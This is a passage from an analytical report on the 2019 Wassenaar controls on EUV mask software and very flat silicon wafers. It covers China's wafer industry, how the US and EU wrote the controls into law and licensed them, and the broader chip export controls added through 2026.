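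The entry names slicing, grinding and polishing, but not crystal growth, etching, cleaning, measurement or epitaxy. Omitting epitaxy is odd, because logic chips often use epitaxial wafers and NSIG's 2021 filing lists its flatness figure of 35 nm under epitaxy. The control also doesn't cover published information. Patents such as Altmann and colleagues' explain a good deal about double-side polishing, although theirs claimed a limit of 130 nm and manufacturers keep their latest recipes secret.

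The finished wafers need no licence under this entry, however flat they are, and the EU's 2020 materials list has no entry for plain silicon wafers. Khan's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020) found that the United States did not control wafer-manufacturing tools or the technical data for them. The only wafers Khan listed as controlled for export to China were made of certain compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements.

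A Chinese chipmaker could therefore buy foreign wafers that a Chinese wafer maker could get help to produce only under a licence. The wafer maker could also buy foreign polishing machines, but the supplier might need a licence to show it how to get the best results from them. Equipment made up 77 per cent of the 4.6 billion yuan that NSIG budgeted for its planned line, including 793 million yuan for 53 polishing machines and 840 million for 27 machines that measure flatness, oxygen and particles. The company reported in April 2021 that its foreign suppliers' governments had not restricted its equipment purchases.

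### The leading suppliers and their Chinese rivals

Five companies dominate the world market for silicon wafers: Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. NSIG put their combined share above 90 per cent in 2021. SIA reported in 2025 that the six largest producers held 92 per cent. If the two figures are comparable, the top five's share has fallen only slightly, if at all. Both figures cover wafers of all sizes, so they do not show which companies make the flattest wafers.

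Chinese capacity has grown much faster than these shares suggest. In *关于2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026), a reply to questions from the Shanghai exchange, NSIG reported that its capacity for 300 mm wafers rose from 650,000 a month in 2024 to 850,000 in 2025. KrASIA's *Eswin wins approval for Shanghai IPO* describes Xi'an-based Eswin as the country's largest supplier of these wafers. Eswin planned to reach 1.2 million a month by 2026 with a second factory. Shanghai AST's 2025 draft prospectus gives a design capacity of 700,000 a month.

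Together these figures come to 2.75 million wafers a month. NSIG cites a forecast by the industry association SEMI that Chinese-owned 300 mm chip factories would have a capacity of about 2.5 million a month in 2026. Three companies could therefore supply all of these factories if they produced at their full planned capacity and all their wafers were good enough for chips. Some are test wafers, which chipmakers use to check their machines. NSIG wants to increase the share of wafers good enough for chips to 80–85 per cent of its sales within one to two years.

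The remaining shortage is mainly in quality. NSIG wrote in July 2026 that China still lacked enough 300 mm wafers, especially in the middle and upper ranges. It also described itself as the only domestic supplier of wafers for advanced processes to many of the main Chinese chipmakers. AST reports selling wafers in volume for advanced memory and logic chips. Both companies were trying to reassure investors or attract new ones, so they had reason to stress their progress.

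Such claims do not show that either company has reached 20 nm flatness. NSIG intended its wafers with 35 nm flatness mainly for 20 to 14 nm chips, but also for some processes of 10 nm and below. A supplier can therefore serve an "advanced" process with wafers that are not flat enough to meet the threshold. NSIG's 2021 table also gives no site size or edge exclusion, so its 35 nm figure can be compared only approximately with the 20 nm threshold.

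China also depends on foreign suppliers for semiconductor-grade polysilicon, the raw material for wafers. SIA reports that Chinese companies lack the equipment and know-how to make it on a large scale, even though China dominates production of the less pure polysilicon used in solar panels. Wacker of Germany and Hemlock of the United States have about three-quarters of the semiconductor-grade market. The wafer entry does not cover polysilicon or the technology for refining it.

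### Subsidy, learning and the control

Chinese companies were already making 300 mm wafers before the 2019 decision. Zing began building its factory in 2014, pulled its first 300 mm ingot in October 2016 and started large-scale production in 2018. AST learned etching and polishing through research on reclaiming used wafers, which it began in 2009, and later learned crystal growth partly by making sapphire. It shipped 300 mm wafers from a pilot line in 2018.

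State support explains much of the later expansion. NSIG's draft transaction report of May 2025 lists the second National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund and other state-backed funds among the investors selling it assets. China also exempts makers of large wafers from import duty on materials and spare parts that domestic companies cannot supply. Eswin raised 4.6 billion yuan in October 2025 as the first unprofitable company to list on Shanghai's STAR Market under new rules, according to Caixin's *China’s STAR Market Embraces Unprofitable Tech With $14.6 Billion ESWIN Debut* (2025).

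Expansion on this scale would have been difficult without investors willing to accept losses. NSIG sold 26 per cent more 300 mm wafers in 2025 than in 2024, but their average price fell by almost 9 per cent and the wafers cost more to produce than they sold for. The group as a whole lost about 1.8 billion yuan. NSIG blamed the slow recovery of the wafer market, domestic competition and the cost of its expansion.

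Wafer makers also needed time and practice. NSIG estimated in 2021 that a chipmaker tests a new wafer for 9 to 18 months before approving it. The company had approvals from 54 customers by September 2020, just before the American control took effect. It attributed faster approvals in early 2021 to a worldwide wafer shortage, not to export controls. In the same filing, it named equipment imports and weak demand as the main risks to its new line. It did not list access to foreign know-how among them, and it described all its main production techniques as its own work, though it was raising money and had an interest in saying so.

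The control could hardly have obstructed the 2021 project, because know-how that only brings a wafer to 35 nm lies outside the entry. A licence requirement would begin to matter when a Chinese company tried to get from 35 nm to 20 nm, since an experienced foreign engineer or machine supplier could save it a lot of trial and error. The continuing shortage of high-grade wafers is consistent with the control having an effect, but the shortage would probably exist anyway, because the established suppliers have decades more experience and chipmakers are reluctant to change wafers that work.

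Free trade in finished wafers may have held Chinese wafer makers back more than the control on know-how did. As long as a Chinese chipmaker could buy the best wafers from Japan or Germany, it had little reason to risk its production on a local supplier that was still learning. The control may have encouraged some chipmakers to look for domestic wafers as a precaution, but the much broader American restrictions that followed gave them a stronger reason.

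## How the two controls entered US and EU law, and what was added later

The United States wrote the two entries into its law on 5 October 2020, ten months after the plenary, and the European Union followed ten weeks later. They adopted almost the same wording, but their licensing rules differ. Both have since added much broader controls on chipmaking.

### The American rule

The BIS rule took effect the day it was published. US law exempts such rules from the usual requirement to invite comments and delay the start date. According to the Federal Register, BIS controlled six "emerging technologies" first because it considered them essential to national security. It made the remaining 2019 changes in a separate rule in March 2021.

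Every entry on the Commerce Control List gives one or more reasons for control, and a chart shows which countries each reason covers. Both chip entries list "national security column 1" as a reason, so an exporter needs a licence for every country except Canada.

Two exceptions relax the licence requirement for friendly countries. Under Technology and Software under Restriction (TSR), a company can export without a licence if the recipient promises in writing not to pass the item to nationals of certain other countries, including China. Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) covers close partners and also requires a signed statement. Neither exception covers exports to China. A third exception allowed exports of some controlled items to civilian users in China until BIS abolished it in June 2020.

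US export rules used to be easier for Hong Kong than for mainland China. The United States suspended the easier terms at the end of June 2020 and stopped treating the city as a separate destination that December. An American exporter of either item must now treat a customer in Hong Kong like one in mainland China, regardless of Hong Kong's own controls. Hong Kong is not a Wassenaar member, but it keeps its own list of strategic goods based on those of the international regimes.

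The licence requirement also applies inside the United States. If a company gives a foreign employee controlled technology or source code, American law treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's country. A Chinese engineer in California may run an EUV mask program, but the employer needs a licence before the engineer can read its source code. A wafer maker in Texas also needs a licence to show a Chinese employee a controlled polishing recipe. Khan notes that the rule does not apply to American citizens or green card holders, so it misses many long-settled engineers.

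The rule also affected investors. Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's blog, explained that "emerging technologies" count as "critical technologies" in the government's review of foreign investment. A foreign investor may therefore have to notify the reviewing committee before buying into a company that develops one. The "emerging" label probably made little difference, because US law also treats items as critical technologies if the international regimes control them for national security. From mid-October 2020, the duty to notify depended largely on whether the company would need a licence to export its technology to the investor's country. If the investor was Chinese, the company would need a licence for either of the two chip items.

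### How freely the United States granted licences

Khan mapped US controls on chip exports to China in the month the two entries took effect, and found that officials decided licences for listed items case by case and had historically approved most of them. This finding covers all listed chip items, so it does not show how officials treated the two new ones, but it suggests that in 2020 exporters of listed items usually faced paperwork and delay. BIS estimated that an application took about half an hour to fill in, but the wait for a decision is much longer.

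The list had also been shrinking. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019. Khan attributes this especially to the removal of controls. In October 2020 the list covered EUV machines and some deposition tools, but no etching machines or chip design software.

Controls on particular customers were much stricter, and could have effects that no control on a single kind of software or know-how could. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations for which exporters need additional licences, and for many of them officials refuse by default. According to Khan, when BIS listed the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018, staff from the American supplier Applied Materials left the company's new $6 billion plant the same day, and engineers from other suppliers, including ASML, soon followed. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

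American law can also apply to products made abroad. A foreign product may need an American licence for export to China if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content, or if its maker used certain controlled American technology or software to produce it. An EUV mask made abroad with American software could fall under the second rule, because the mask is also on the control list.

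### The European rule

The European Commission adopted Delegated Regulation 2020/1749 on 7 October 2020, two days after the American rule. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then had two months to object. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 14 December and entered into force the next day.

The EU has a common control list, but each member state issues its own licences. A German company applies to the federal export control office and a Dutch company to its own government. National officials weigh security, foreign policy and the risk that the buyer will divert the item. If another member state has refused an essentially identical export in the past three years, they must consult it, but they can still grant the licence. Refusals are not the norm across the EU. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control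 of exports* (2026) puts the dual-use exports that member states authorised in 2024 at €77.6 billion.

A general authorisation called EU001 allows companies to send most listed items to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States without applying each time. It does not cover China, South Korea or Taiwan. Samsung in South Korea and TSMC in Taiwan are two of the largest users of EUV, so a European supplier of mask software needs a licence for some of its most important customers, although one licence can cover many deliveries. The American STA exception does include South Korea.

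### Two imagined exports to Shanghai

In early 2021, an American supplier seeking to sell an EUV mask program to a foundry in Shanghai would have classified the program as 3D003, found that no license exception applied and checked the customer against the Entity List. If the customer was SMIC, the license application would almost certainly have failed. BIS had listed SMIC on 18 December 2020, with a presumption of denial for items needed only for chips of 10 nm and below, expressly including EUV technology. Ordinary case-by-case review under the new entry had therefore lasted less than eleven weeks for the most likely Chinese buyer.

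A Dutch supplier would apply for a licence from the Dutch government, which had no equivalent blacklist but had already declined to renew ASML's licence to sell an EUV machine to China. It therefore had little reason to approve software for the same purpose.

Now suppose that a wafer maker in Shanghai wants to learn how to polish wafers to a flatness of 20 nm. An American company would need a licence under 3E004 to send the recipe, and so would a German one. The two systems differ more when the knowledge travels in someone's head:

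| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | BIS, with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy | The exporter's national government |
| E-mailing the recipe to Shanghai | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Showing it to a Chinese engineer at the home factory | Counts as an export to China | Generally does not count as an export |
| Explaining it in person in Shanghai | Needs a licence | Generally needs one only for certain military or weapons-related uses |
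| Passing it on from a third country | May need another American licence | Generally outside EU control, unless the licence sets conditions |

The European gap matters more for wafers than for mask software, because a wafer maker could learn a good deal from a few weeks with an experienced engineer, while a software buyer needs the program itself. European companies still have a commercial reason to keep their recipes secret, and employment contracts usually forbid staff to share them.

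### The additions of 2021

Wassenaar members adopted further chip controls in December 2021, even though no plenary met that year. It is therefore only roughly right to describe the two 2019 entries as among the last major chip controls that all members agreed, as some accounts do.

One of the 2021 controls covers software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel through which the current flows. This reduces leakage when the transistors are very small. Samsung began producing the first such chips in 2022. The members also added gallium oxide and diamond as substrate materials. Both can withstand higher voltages than silicon, which makes them useful for power electronics and potentially for radar.

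The design-software entry was at least as significant as the two from 2019. It put some chip-design tools under a control shared by all members, a little over a year after Khan had found that no list-based controls covered such tools. The United States published its version in August 2022, and the EU's took effect in January 2023.

### Russia and the smaller group

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made consensus much harder to reach. An article on the legal site Mondaq states that Russia has since "consistently vetoed additions" to the Wassenaar list. The law firm Hogan Lovells also reports that Russia has vetoed updates.

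These accounts slightly overstate the deadlock. The EU's 2025 and 2026 updates both included decisions that the international regimes had made the year before, and The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) names the Wassenaar Arrangement as one source of the 2026 changes. The members also agreed on officers for 2026, including South Korea as plenary chair, according to the chair's statement from the Wassenaar Arrangement (2025). Russia has not stopped the Arrangement from working, but many of the newer chip controls have had to be adopted outside it.

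That route began with national lists. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, and the Dutch ones covered ASML's more advanced DUV machines. According to Hogan Lovells, other EU states, including France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, have adopted national lists for emerging technologies. The lists can differ in wording, so companies face several versions of what was meant to be the same control. EU law partly remedies this. According to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), the Commission publishes the national lists together, and one member state can then require licences for items on another's list.

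In September 2024 the United States joined this effort with a rule on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and technology for making gate-all-around chips. The controls apply worldwide, but BIS created a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent ones. A government could therefore spare its companies much of the US paperwork by adopting the same controls. This system needed no treaty or joint vote, and Russia had no say in it.

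### American controls on software after 2022

The United States had meanwhile imposed broader controls on its own. On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also required a licence for almost any American item destined for a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, and limited the help American citizens could give such factories. In October 2020, Cleary Trade Watch had expected BIS to focus on proposing controls to the international regimes and to add new ones gradually.

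This made the software entry less important. A Chinese foundry able to use an EUV mask program would almost certainly count as an advanced factory, so an American supplier would need a licence even without 3D003. The wafer entry lost less of its effect, because a company that only makes wafers does not produce chips and so falls outside the rule on advanced factories.

In December 2024 BIS added controls on computational lithography software for DUV multipatterning, which splits one layer among several masks. The Wassenaar members had left DUV software out of their 2019 control. The same package extended American control over equipment made abroad with American technology, but exempted equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and some other partners. SMIC had by then been making 7 nm-class chips for more than two years, so the software control came too late to prevent that. It may have made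 it harder for SMIC to improve the process with newer versions of foreign programs.

The 2025 restrictions on chip-design software lasted only about six weeks. In late May, BIS sent letters to the main suppliers, including Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, requiring licences for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce in which China eased its own restrictions on rare earths. A Wassenaar control is harder to trade away or correct because removing an entry from the list requires every member's consent.

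### The EU's "500 series"

Until 2025 the EU's common list mainly followed what the international regimes had agreed. The 2025 update, which took effect on 15 November, also included items that EU member states had endorsed but the regimes had not been able to agree on unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. These items have numbers in the 500s, such as 3B501 for chipmaking equipment, to distinguish them from entries that all Wassenaar members have agreed. The United Kingdom then replaced its own national controls on emerging technologies with matching 500-series entries, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

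The Commission announced the next update on 14 September 2026. *Check your material master* (2026), a guide by the German customs software supplier AEB, lists it as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, in force from 20 November 2026. The update added equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks, machines that clean wafers one at a time, and equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals used in the newest chips. It also extended the control on advanced computing chips.

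In 2019, all 42 Wassenaar members, including Russia, accepted a control on software for designing EUV masks. In 2026, the EU listed equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks without the members' unanimous agreement. AEB places this equipment under 3B501.

Bollhalder (2026), in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*, describes the additional items as the EU's own controls, beyond those of the multilateral regimes. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes them more cautiously, as items that member states had committed, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, to control uniformly. On that account, the EU was carrying out its members' commitments, even though the Arrangement as a whole had not adopted the controls.

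Neither AEB nor The Brussels Times mentions a change to 3D003 or 3E004 in the 2026 update. Both note that the Commission revised some technical definitions and parameters, so the wording of the two controls may have changed slightly. The Wassenaar members were due to meet in Vienna in December 2026, but no outcome had been reported by 5 December.

### Shared controls or a smaller club

Some in the chip industry argue that the Wassenaar Arrangement is the wrong place to pursue a policy towards China, and that the countries that make the key tools should agree on controls among themselves. The arrangement's founding text rules out targeting a state, its criteria concern military uses, and any one member can block a change. A government that wants to slow a particular country's chip industry has to express that aim as a technical threshold and hope that other members apply it for the same purpose.

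Defenders of the Arrangement reply that controls work best when every supplier shares them. Cleary Trade Watch acknowledged that the multilateral route would delay controls, but considered it more effective because buyers could not turn to a foreign source. BIS also had a commercial reason to prefer this route, since common rules put American companies on an equal footing with their competitors. The period after October 2022 supports the case for shared controls, because Chinese chipmakers could keep ordering advanced DUV machines from ASML during the almost eleven months between the American rule and the Dutch one.

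The two positions are closer than they appear, because a control needs the supplier countries to take part and hardly any others. For EUV mask software, the United States, the Netherlands and Germany would cover the three dominant companies. For very flat wafers, the essential countries are Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Russia supplies neither, so leaving it out would not weaken the controls. Taiwan is a major wafer supplier but cannot join the Wassenaar Arrangement because of its legal status. A smaller group that included Taiwan could therefore control wafer technology more completely than the Arrangement does.

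A smaller group, however, has no voting rule to protect its weaker members. Holland High Tech, a Dutch technology network, notes that the Netherlands restricted ASML's exports under American pressure, and that a common EU list is partly meant to keep countries from facing such pressure alone. The dispute returned in late 2026, when the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, threatened new restrictions on ASML's business in China. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, replied that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (2026) summarises the European position as "agreed not imposed".
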